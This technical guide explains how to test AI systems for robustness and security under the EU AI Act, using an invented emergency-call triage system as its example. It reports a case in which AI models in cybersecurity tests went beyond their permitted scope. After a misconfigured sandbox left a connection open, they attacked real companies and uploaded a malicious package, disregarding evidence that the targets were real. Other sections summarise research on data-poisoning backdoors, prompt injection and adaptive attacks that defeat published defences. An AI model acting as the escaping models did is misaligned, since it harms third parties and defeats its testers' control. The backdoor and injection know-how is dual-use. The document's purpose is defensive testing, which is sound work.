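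Distribution shift means that the data a system receives in use differ statistically from the data it learned from. AESIA distinguishes two forms of such drift over time, one in which the inputs change and one in which the same inputs come to require different outputs. A heatwave that brings a surge of emergency calls about heatstroke changes the inputs. The provider can simulate this by keeping one season or region out of the training data and testing on it. If doctors decide that a symptom once thought harmless needs an ambulance, the same calls now require a different output. Tests on old recordings with their old labels cannot detect this change, so experts have to label the recordings again.

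A shift can stay inside the system's intended domain or go beyond it. In ISO's example of a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany, a poor microphone is a disturbance within the domain, while Austrian German lies outside it. ISO still considers it useful to test Austrian German, because users then know what happens if they try it. Such testing is less optional for the invented system, since emergency centres near a border will get such callers regardless of the instructions. A change in proportions also counts as a shift. A recogniser that its provider validated on equal numbers of men and women may perform differently where 80% of the speakers are men.

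One of ISO's methods measures performance under normal and changed conditions and treats the system as robust if the drop in performance is smaller than a limit set beforehand. The invented system would still have to meet its absolute limit on missed urgent calls. ISO also requires testing each disturbance separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. A storm, for instance, brings wind noise, broken audio and a surge in calls in the same hour.

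Fault injection means breaking part of a system on purpose to see what the rest does. On a test copy of the invented system, the provider could cut the network link to the map tool in the middle of a call, delay an adapter by thirty seconds, or restart the ranking service at the busiest moment. It should also make the map tool return a plausible location in the wrong town, because a wrong answer in the right format is harder to notice than a dead link. In each case the provider records whether the system detected the fault, what the dispatcher saw in the meantime, and whether any calls disappeared from the queue. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes reporting "recovery success and time to safety" along with error rates.

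Researchers have used fault injection to test agents, AI systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made tools, logins and connections fail with a probability of 20%. Most models succeeded almost as often with these faults as without them. These results seem hard to reconcile with those of Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), who analysed failed attempts at business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. On average, in about 80% of the failures, the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search, and some agents carried on as if the action had worked.

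The kind of fault probably explains much of the difference. If a tool fails at random one time in five, an agent that retries will usually succeed, and the chance of three failures in a row is less than 1%. Retrying does not help when the agent is searching for the wrong customer. A provider that injects only brief, random faults may therefore conclude that its system handles faults well when it has tested only the system's ability to retry.

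### How many tests are enough

If a system fails on a share *p* of all cases, its chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, and its chance of passing all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When it passes them all, statisticians usually set the upper bound on its failure rate at the *p* for which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%.

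The exact figures are 299 clean tests to show a rate below 1% and 2,995 to show one below 0.1%, as Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates for tests that look for harmful outputs. Each failure during the test raises the number:

| Failures during the test | Tests needed for a rate below 1% | Tests needed for a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
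| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

A provider that plans for exactly 299 tests risks failing a system that is well within the limit. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would get through 299 tests without a failure only about 22% of the time. With about 1,950 tests and up to 12 permitted failures, the same system would pass roughly four times in five, and a system at the limit would still pass at most one time in twenty.

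The number of test calls needed multiplies because each limit applies separately to each combination of group and disturbance. If the invented system supports ten languages and the provider tests three kinds of background noise, there are 30 combinations. At 299 urgent calls each, the provider needs 8,970. If one call in twenty is urgent, it would have to collect about 180,000 random calls to find that many, so it will have to select urgent calls directly and pay experienced dispatchers to judge them.

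Accepting a lower level of confidence means fewer tests are needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing learned control policies, needs about 45 clean runs to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, whereas 95% confidence would take 59. The paper also suggests starting with a small test and continuing only while success still looks feasible. This can save a lot of effort, but the ordinary bound on the failure rate assumes that the tester fixed the number of tests in advance. A tester who checks after every batch and stops as soon as the results look favourable will approve bad systems more than 5% of the time. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses a bound that remains valid whenever the tester stops, but it requires somewhat more tests.

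The sixth step of the Spanish procedure creates a similar risk, because it has the provider repeat the process until the system reaches its goal. Suppose a system fails on exactly 1% of cases and ten rounds of changes don't improve it. If each round ends with a new test of 299 cases, there is about a 40% chance that the system gets through at least one of the ten tests without a failure. The provider should therefore keep a record of every round, including the failed ones, and reserve a final set of cases that it uses only once.

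Testing alone is impractical for very rare failures. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*. The paper combines sampling with formal proof. If a proof covers 99% of the cases that occur in use, the tester needs to sample only the remaining 1%, and thirty million runs are enough. That is still far too many for a test with recorded calls, but feasible for a small piece of software that runs in microseconds.

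### When the count says less than it seems to

All these figures assume that the tests are independent. Ten altered versions of the same police report are not independent, because a system that misreads one is likely to misread the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions of each case and ρ measures how strongly their results agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). A hundred reports in ten versions each make 1,000 tests, which carry about as much information as 526 independent tests if ρ is 0.1, or about 182 if ρ is 0.5.

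A published result can also leave the unit unclear. Kaur cites a safety test of Claude 2, an early language model from Anthropic, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a refusal. The testers had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive individual responses, but the published numbers support only an estimate of the rate per prompt, not per response.

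A worse problem arises if the test cases do not resemble real use. The 3/*n* bound applies only to the population from which the tester drew the cases. If the system fails only with callers who whisper, and no test caller whispers, it can pass a million tests and still fail every whispering caller. Kaur measured such a gap by comparing two well-known collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On one scale, prompts within the collections had a similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries. Kaur adds that real attackers' prompts might be closer to the collections than ordinary queries are.

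The proportions of cases in a test set also affect the measured accuracy, even when every type of case is present. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while a colleague who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%, though neither has made a mistake. With the actual proportions in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%.

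Wiesbrock concludes that critical and normal situations must appear in the test set as often as they occur in use. Such a test set would contain very few cases of the rarest and most dangerous kinds. But Wiesbrock also notes that both testers could have reached 90.7% by weighting their results. By weighting its results in the same way, the provider of the invented system can test at least 299 urgent calls in each language, however rare the language, and still estimate the overall rate. It checks each group against the limit, then weights the groups by their share of real calls, which the emergency centres can supply from their records.

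### Agents that succeed once but not every time

Many agents behave differently when they repeat the same task under the same conditions. If an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs and the runs are independent, the probability of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Researchers distinguish between succeeding at least once in *k* runs, written pass@k, and succeeding in all of them, written pass^k. To estimate pass^k for a task, they take all possible groups of *k* runs and calculate the share in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeded in nine runs out of ten, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain no failure, so its estimated pass^2 is 80%.

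Li and colleagues gave language models 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task twenty times. A run counted as a success only if it changed the right records and nothing else. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues tested agents that operate a desktop computer. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) includes five repeat runs of 87 tasks.

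| Study and agent | Runs per task | Average success per run | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | – | 47.5% |
| Li and colleagues: Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | – | 17.6% |
| Li and colleagues: Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues: Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 10 | – | about 78% | about 36% |
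| *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*: Sonnet | 5 | 19.3% | 27.6% | 13.8% |

Figures in the last column can be compared only within a study, because twenty successes are harder to achieve than five. Within one study, Claude Opus 5 beats Kimi-K3 by nine percentage points on the average run, but completes almost three times as many tasks without a single failure. Coding agents also score much lower when every run must succeed. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores were two to three times as high when at least one of three runs had to succeed as when all three did.

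The results also show why the simple formula does not fit a mixed set of tasks. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would complete only about 0.03% of them twenty times in a row. It completed 47.5%, because its failures cluster in particular tasks while it completes many others every time. A provider can therefore look for the weak tasks and exclude them from the operating conditions or give them to people, which would not be possible if the agent failed at random across all tasks.

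Part of the variation comes from the random way in which language models choose words, but removing that randomness does not always help. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed it, two of three agents became more reliable and the third became less so. Clearer instructions helped more. The share of tasks that GPT-5 solved in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58% when the instructions spelled out what counted as success. However, the rewritten instructions drew on the scripts that graded the tasks, and users seldom know what they want so precisely. Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's share from 61% to 56%.

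Rabanser and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, five times each, and then again with reworded instructions, altered data formats and injected faults. Success rates rose considerably over the two years, but the combined reliability score improved only slightly. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning still disrupted many models' performance, although the latest ones were somewhat less affected. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

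The combined score should be read with some care. Resistance to faults was already near its maximum for most models, so that part could hardly improve. An agent that always fails is also perfectly consistent, so consistency is not the same as quality. The study used only two sets of tasks and one software framework for each. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* reports each measure separately instead of combining them, and has the tester set a minimum for each before the runs begin. This is better practice for a high-risk system, because a good result on costs or speed should not make up for a bad one on errors.

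Five or twenty runs can show that an agent is unreliable, but they are too few to establish that it is reliable. If an agent succeeds in all twenty runs of a task, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for that task is still about 14%. With five successes in five runs, the bound is 45%. The provider of the invented system could replay each test call five times to see whether the call's rank changes, but it would need hundreds of different calls to show that the system misses at most 1% of urgent ones.

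### How good results can mislead

Test data can leak into training through identical recordings in both sets or through less obvious overlaps. ISO asks testers to keep the two sets independent in meaning as far as is reasonably practical. Suppose a system judges the urgency of emergency calls, and dozens of people call 112 about the same factory fire. If the provider divides its recordings at random, some of those calls go into training and others into the test, and the system can do well on the test by recognising the fire instead of judging the urgency. The provider should put all calls about one incident into the same set. With public benchmarks, an agent with web access may also look up the answers.

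The answer key may be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a popular customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy was considerably higher on the clean tasks. In a test for a 1% miss rate, a few wrong labels can change the result. If the dispatchers mislabel 2% of the calls, a perfect system will appear to fail. The provider should therefore have every apparent miss reviewed, along with a sample of the apparent successes.

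Averages can hide a weak group, as with the callers whose language accounts for only 5% of urgent calls, or a task for which the system is unsuitable. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average success rate of 32%, but it succeeded in 69% of its runs on retail tasks and 8% on car insurance. Averages can also make performance seem more stable than it is. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, many earlier successes became worse and many earlier failures became better when the agents repeated their tasks. These changes cancelled out, so the average score hardly moved.

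Finally, the test hardware may differ from the hardware of the deployed system. Developers often compress a model to fit a smaller machine by storing its numbers with fewer digits, which can change its answers. ISO therefore recommends a new statistical assessment after any change in arithmetic or underlying software. Even a formal proof may not hold on a chip that rounds its results if the proof is based on exact arithmetic. AESIA advises testing on machines that match the final ones in memory, processor, precision and speed. If the customer installs the system, AESIA wants the provider to state the minimum hardware in the instructions.

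In the invented system, a slow server in an emergency centre could break the ten-second limit on ranking even if the model made no errors. Load can also affect the model's answers. A server that handles many requests at once may group its calculations differently, and Rabanser and colleagues list this among the reasons why a model can give different outputs even with its deliberate randomness switched off. A provider that tests only speed under heavy load has therefore not tested how accurate the system is when most people call.

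## Testing against deliberate attack

Random tests are not enough against an attacker who chooses the inputs. If one sound in a million makes the invented emergency-call system move a harmless call to the top of the queue, a random sample of calls will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it once can use it repeatedly. Testers working under Article 15(5), the AI Act's paragraph on attacks, therefore have to search for failures, and their results depend on how well they search.

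### What a test measures for each attack

The first five rows of the table come from Article 15(5). The Act does not mention prompt injection, but the draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282 (CEN and CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026) defines it.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the attack changes | What a test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Some of the training data | What the model learns | How many planted examples change the model, and how many of them the provider's checks catch |
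| Model poisoning | A ready-made component, before the provider receives it | The numbers inside the model | Whether the planted behaviour survives the provider's own training and checks |
| Adversarial examples | An input to the finished system | The output for that input | How often the attack works, for a given size of change and number of attempts |
| Confidentiality attacks | Queries to the finished system | Nothing in the system, but information leaks out | How much the attacker learns beyond what guessing would give |
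| Model flaws | Access to a system that already has a weakness | Depends on the weakness | Whether a tester can use a known weakness to alter the system's behaviour |
| Prompt injection | Text that a language model reads | The task the model carries out | How often the model follows the attacker's instruction |

### Poisoned data and backdoors

AESIA (2025) has published a guide to cybersecurity as well as the one on robustness. In one of its examples, a company trains a camera system to record which employees are at work. An employee who can change the labels on the training images could link their own face to a colleague's name.

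The Act mentions only the poisoning of training data, but the draft standard's definition of data poisoning also includes data that a system retrieves while it runs. Under the draft, adding a false street to the database behind the invented system's map tool is data poisoning, even though no model has learned from it.

Ordinary tests are least likely to find a backdoor, which changes a model's behaviour only when the input contains a trigger phrase. A poisoned language adapter could transcribe every test call correctly but omit the word "unconscious" only in calls that mention a certain street.

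In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each poisoned document contained some normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the phrase.

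The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 already means noticeably worse text, and the trigger phrase raised the score by more than 200.

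Souly and colleagues also experimented with fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. These experiments are more relevant to a provider that adapts an existing model. When the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the backdoor worked. The invented provider would train its language adapters in a similar way, although the experiments used text models, not speech recognisers.

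The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour in models much smaller than today's leading ones, so it is not a general threshold. A more complicated behaviour may need more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into a useful assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

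*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed backdoors through those later stages in models that write computer commands. In models with 4 billion parameters, one kind of poison worked in about 1% of attempts after the first stage, 16% after the next and 12.5% at the end, though the final figure ranged from about 2% to 22%. In models with 0.6 billion parameters, the final figure was only about 1%, and a second kind of poison did not work. Without the trigger phrase, the poisoned models almost never produced the attacker's command. Because later training can make a backdoor more effective, a provider should test the finished model as well as the base model it started from.

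Filtering the training data helps only if the poisoned examples look suspicious. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a backdoor planted through fine-tuning examples whose answers contained only a word of agreement such as "Sure". The model learned to comply with harmful requests, but a filter for harmful text would have found nothing. AESIA recommends searching the training data for statistical outliers, but warns against deleting valid extreme cases along with the poisoned ones. Losing valid cases would be serious for an emergency service, because the most unusual recordings may be the ones its system most needs to learn from.

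To test its defences, the provider can plant poisoned recordings in a copy of its training data and see whether colleagues who do not know the trigger phrase find them. It then trains a test adapter and takes the three measurements that Souly and colleagues used: how often the trigger phrase works, how often the model behaves normally without it, and how often it behaves normally after a similar but incorrect phrase. This tests the provider's checks, but it cannot show that the real adapter has no backdoor, because nobody knows which phrase to try.

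The problem is worse with model poisoning, since the provider may never see the data used to train a ready-made component. AESIA recommends regular code scans and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, to find backdoors. A code scan can find a vulnerable library or malicious code hidden in a model file, but it can't find a backdoor that the model learned in training, because it doesn't cover the model's parameters. The provider therefore has to rely largely on knowing who made the component and what it was made from.

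### Attacks on the finished system

The draft standard defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. AESIA mentions a T-shirt whose pattern makes the attendance camera mistake the wearer for somebody else. The tester sets a limit on the size of the change and then looks for the most damaging change within it. For the invented system, the change could be a background sound no louder than the traffic noise in the first requirement. A system that misses fewer than 1% of urgent calls with real traffic in the background could miss nearly all of them with a sound designed to make it fail.

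In a confidentiality attack, the attacker may want to copy the model, reconstruct its training data, or find out whether a particular person's record was in that data (membership inference). AESIA considers membership inference a relevant risk even for a system trained on ten years of anonymised applications for public aid. To test for this, the invented provider could give a tester 1,000 recordings, half of them from the training data, and ask which ones those are. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The provider should also check the tester's most confident answers, because an overall score of 51% could hide a few callers whom the tester identifies every time.

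"Model flaws" is the least clear item on the Act's list. Nolte and colleagues find no established equivalent in machine-learning research, and propose reading the term as flaws that let someone exploit a weakness specific to AI. They count a weakness as specific to AI if it would disappear once a model without AI, such as a set of fixed rules, replaced the AI model. A stolen administrator password would still work after the replacement, so it is not specific to AI, but Article 15(5) still covers it as a weakness of the system. AESIA reads the term more widely and includes mistakes in how the provider connects the model to other software.

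The invented ranking model might put every call containing the word "shooting" in the top class, regardless of how calm the caller is or what else the call contains. An attacker could exploit that by saying the word, without any specially crafted audio. The provider can find such flaws by checking which failures from its robustness tests somebody could cause on purpose.

### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text that reaches a language model as data but that its writer wants the model to obey as an instruction. The draft standard distinguishes direct injections, in which the attacker gives the instructions straight to the system, from indirect ones, in which the attacker puts them in a document, web page or other source that the system processes later. A tool's description can also contain such instructions, which matters most for agents.

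The Act does not use the term "prompt injection", but this hardly matters in practice because Article 15(5) covers attempts to alter a system's outputs in general terms. An injection may also count as an input designed to make the model err.

If the invented system ranks calls with a language model that reads the transcripts, every caller can add text to that model's input by speaking. A caller who dictates an instruction to rank the call first does not fit either definition exactly. The words arrive live, as in a direct injection, but the user is the dispatcher, and the model receives the words as part of a transcript. An instruction in the map data would clearly be an indirect injection. The provider needs to test for instructions in both speech and map data, however it classifies them.

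The test should also check whether the system still does its job. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) counts an agent as failing if it notices the injection but does not complete the user's task. The same standard makes sense for emergency calls, because a frightened caller may well say "put me first" without attacking the system.

### How prEN 18282 organises measures and tests

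The draft standard first covers the system's circumstances, then its vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the resulting risks. The clause on measures addresses each of the five items from Article 15(5) in turn under the same headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The draft defines "detect" as identifying attacks or attempted attacks, and "control" as limiting, containing or managing their consequences over time. A separate part covers threats related to generative AI.

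The invented provider could take all five kinds of measures against a poisoned adapter. It could accept recordings only from emergency centres it knows (prevent), compare the new adapter's transcripts with those of the old one (detect), withdraw the new adapter if the transcripts differ suspiciously (respond), and retrain it without the bad recordings (resolve). It could also release each adapter to a single centre first, to limit the damage if the other measures failed (control).

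The clause on testing covers acceptance criteria and the life-cycle events that trigger a test. It has separate parts on poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and exploitation of the model or algorithm. Another part covers composite testing and red-team testing, in which testers play the attacker. The part on adversarial attacks covers which attacks are relevant, how to design and run the tests, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge.

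Following the finished standard will not be enough to secure a whole system, because the draft leaves out conventional cybersecurity, such as protecting the servers. The draft also lets providers use another measure when a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as they can justify this in the technical documentation.

AESIA's examples suggest when to test. The provider of the attendance system scans for vulnerabilities at every release and whenever it adds training data, and has an external audit once a year. The provider of a system for granting public aid has one team that develops the model and another that runs automated attacks after every change. These attacks imitate known ones, so they are good at catching an old weakness that has returned but provide little evidence of how the system would handle new attacks.

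### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates security

A developer can build a defence that blocks every attack in a published set, but an attacker can then study the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined how much difference this makes for twelve published defences for language models. Some protected against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. The defences relied on carefully worded instructions, training on known attacks, separate filter models, or a check that was supposed to be secret from attackers. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

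For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to break it. Their automated attackers repeatedly generated attacks, scored the responses and used the best attempts to write new ones. More than 500 people also competed online to break some of the defences.

Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. Two of the defences that relied on wording let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a fixed set, but over 95% of the adaptive ones. The most resistant filter model let through 71%. On a selected group of scenarios, the fixed attacks never succeeded, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

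Knowledge of the defence also helped the attack. One of the twelve defences runs the model a second time with a harmless request and raises an alarm if the model tries to take the same actions again. The automated attack beat this defence 76% of the time without information about the second run and 95% of the time with it.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. A provider needs to know both. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested current models with different limits on attacker queries. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the highest limit. A resistance figure therefore means little without the query limit used in the test.

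Some developers have responded by moving protection out of the model and into ordinary software that checks what the model does. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this approach. An adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine systems with different defences. Every defence that relied on the model itself eventually failed, while a filter that checked each response before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

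This success may not carry over to other tasks. Software can search a response for a password it knows, but no simple program can recognise that a call has the wrong urgency. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also points out that developers usually test these outside defences with fixed sets of attacks, just as they tested the earlier ones.

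These attacks were not a random sample of everything a future attacker might try, so the provider cannot use the usual sample-size calculation, which would put the failure rate below about 0.02% after 15,000 random tests without a failure. The provider can report only that a particular attacker, with a particular budget, did not succeed.

### Writing a requirement for attacks

A requirement for resistance to attack should state what the testers know, what they can access and how many attempts they have. The invented provider could require, again with invented figures, that four specialists with the full design documents, 20 working days and 20,000 test calls find no method that puts more than 20% of non-urgent calls in the top class. The first robustness requirement already allows 15% without an attack.

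The specialists get the design documents because attackers may eventually learn how the system works. Security researchers commonly assume that an attacker knows everything about a defence except secrets such as passwords. AESIA recommends making the model harder for attackers to identify, which may slow them down, but if a system passes only because its testers knew too little, the result is weak evidence that it can withstand attack.

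*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences against three kinds of attacker, a design that providers could copy. The first does not know the defence and uses a standard attack, the second refines the attack against each defence in up to ten rounds, and the third reuses attacks refined against a different agent. If only the second succeeds, the defence may still stop casual attackers, but it will not stop someone who can refine attacks against the product.

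When the testers find a method that seems to work, the provider should try it on several hundred new calls. The sample-size calculation applies again because the method is now fixed and the calls are a random sample. People should check some of the results, since Nasr and colleagues found that models used to judge whether an attack has succeeded can be fooled.

### Isolating the test environment

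A provider that runs an automated attacker against a test copy must ensure that the attacker cannot reach anything else. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some tests of its Claude models had not been isolated in this way. The models' task was to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve secret information. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

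Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, attacked a real company with the same name, and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. A third model broke into another company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. Neither Anthropic nor its partner had noticed the open connection, and the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

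In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In September, it reported a fourth incident, which its first search had missed, and revised that judgement. It still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four, but it now found that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to do harm to complete their task. A tester should therefore not count on the attacking model to notice that it has left the test.

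Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its new rules for cybersecurity tests include several more:

- Tests run in a hardened sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection leads to the model, and the tester checks this before every evaluation.
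- Before the real test, the model tries to escape under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed. They tell the model not to use the internet instead of claiming that there is none.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

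The monitor should not depend on the model's own account of what it is doing. A new type of monitor that Anthropic tried, which reads the model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

When testing the invented system, the greatest danger is a connection to the live emergency service. A flood of test calls could keep real callers waiting, and a single convincing one could send an ambulance to an empty house. The test copy should have no connection to the phone network, the dispatchers' queue or the live map service. The provider also has to keep its poisoned adapters out of the store from which emergency centres load the real ones. Before each run, a short program can try to contact an outside server that the provider controls, and cancel the run if it succeeds.

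The AI Act exempts most testing before release, so Article 15 does not itself require any of this. The provider has to require isolation in its own test plan.

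## Deciding when the system should stop relying on its own output

A fallback is useful only if it starts in time. The trigger is the measured condition that starts it. A trigger can apply to a single case, such as one emergency call, or to the whole system.

| Trigger | What the provider measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The model's estimate that its answer is right | The estimate is often too high |
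| Unfamiliar input | How far an input differs from the training data | The model may handle an unusual input perfectly well |
| Disagreement | Whether two models give different answers | Both models can make the same error |
| Broken rule or physical limit | Whether an output is impossible or forbidden | Plausible errors get through |
| Missed deadline | Time since the input arrived | Wrong answers that arrive on time get through |
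| Failed service | Whether a component answers a regular test request | A component can pass the test and still return wrong results |

The last three don't depend on the model's evaluation of its own output, so a provider should set them up first. In the hypothetical emergency-call system, a simple rule could reject any location from the map tool that is out of range of the phone mast carrying the call. This would catch many locations that look plausible but are in the wrong town.

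Deadlines matter even when no lives are at stake. In AESIA's employee promotion example, the provider logs how long each evaluation takes, because an employee whose score arrives late could lose a place in the ranking. AESIA also recommends that the system shut down automatically if it raises an alert and nobody responds within a time established as safe. An emergency centre may need something other than a shutdown, but it should still check whether anyone has reacted to an alert.

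### Confidence and calibration

A model's confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely its answer is to be right. The model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be right.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. One model's confidence drops when it is wrong, so people can check the doubtful answers, whereas the other model's errors look just like its correct answers. The paper attributes this difference to calibration, but a perfectly calibrated model can have the same problem. If a model reports 0.9 for every answer and is right 90% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to decide when to stop relying on its output.

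A trigger also needs discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, define two common measures of calibration. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result depends partly on how the tester draws the groups. The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.01 if it is right and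 0.81 if it is wrong. A model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability of being right, but the score also reflects accuracy and discrimination.

A provider can often correct poor calibration after training. AESIA lists two methods, isotonic regression and Platt scaling, which use cases with known answers to convert raw confidence into a more realistic probability. Neither method moves a less confident answer above a more confident one, so they cannot make the model better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

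### When to hand a case to a person

Let *p* be the probability that the system's answer is right. If the system keeps the case, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × the cost of an error. If it hands the case to a person, it pays the cost of a hand-over whether or not its own answer was right. It should therefore hand over when

(1 − *p*) × cost of an error > cost of a hand-over,

which is the same as *p* < 1 − (cost of a hand-over ÷ cost of an error). If an error costs 50 times as much as a hand-over, the threshold is 1 − 1/50 = 0.98. The computer scientist C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the version for several classes, in which the system compares the probability of the most likely class with the threshold.

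The simple rule treats all errors as equally serious. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sets out a more general rule, in which the system calculates the expected loss from each possible answer and gives the answer with the lowest, unless the loss from a hand-over is lower still. Suppose that in the invented system, ranking an urgent call too low is 50 times as bad as a hand-over, and putting a non-urgent call in the top class is twice as bad as a hand-over. If a hand-over has a loss of 1 and *u* is the probability that the call is urgent, a low rank has an expected loss of 50*u* and a high rank 2(1 − *u*). The system should therefore rank the call low if *u* is below 2%, rank it high if *u* is above 50%, and hand over everything in between.

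A hand-over takes the dispatcher's time and can delay other callers, and dispatchers make errors too. These drawbacks are greater during a storm than on a quiet morning, so the best threshold for handing over also changes.

Chow's rule also needs accurate probability estimates. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates contain large errors. If a model reports 0.99 but is right only 95% of the time, the system keeps the case even though the expected loss is 2.5 times that of handing it over. Accuracy matters most near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A provider with a threshold of 0.98 should therefore concentrate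 its calibration data around that value.

### The share of cases handled and the error rate on them

With a stricter threshold, the system keeps fewer cases but usually has a lower error rate on them. Researchers call the share of cases it keeps "coverage". The table uses invented figures for 10,000 cases, with one error counted as equally bad as 50 hand-overs.

| Minimum confidence | Cases the system keeps | Errors among them | Error rate | Total cost in hand-overs |
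|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 300 | 3.0% | 15,000 |
| 0.90 | 9,000 | 135 | 1.5% | 7,750 |
| 0.98 | 7,000 | 35 | 0.5% | 4,750 |
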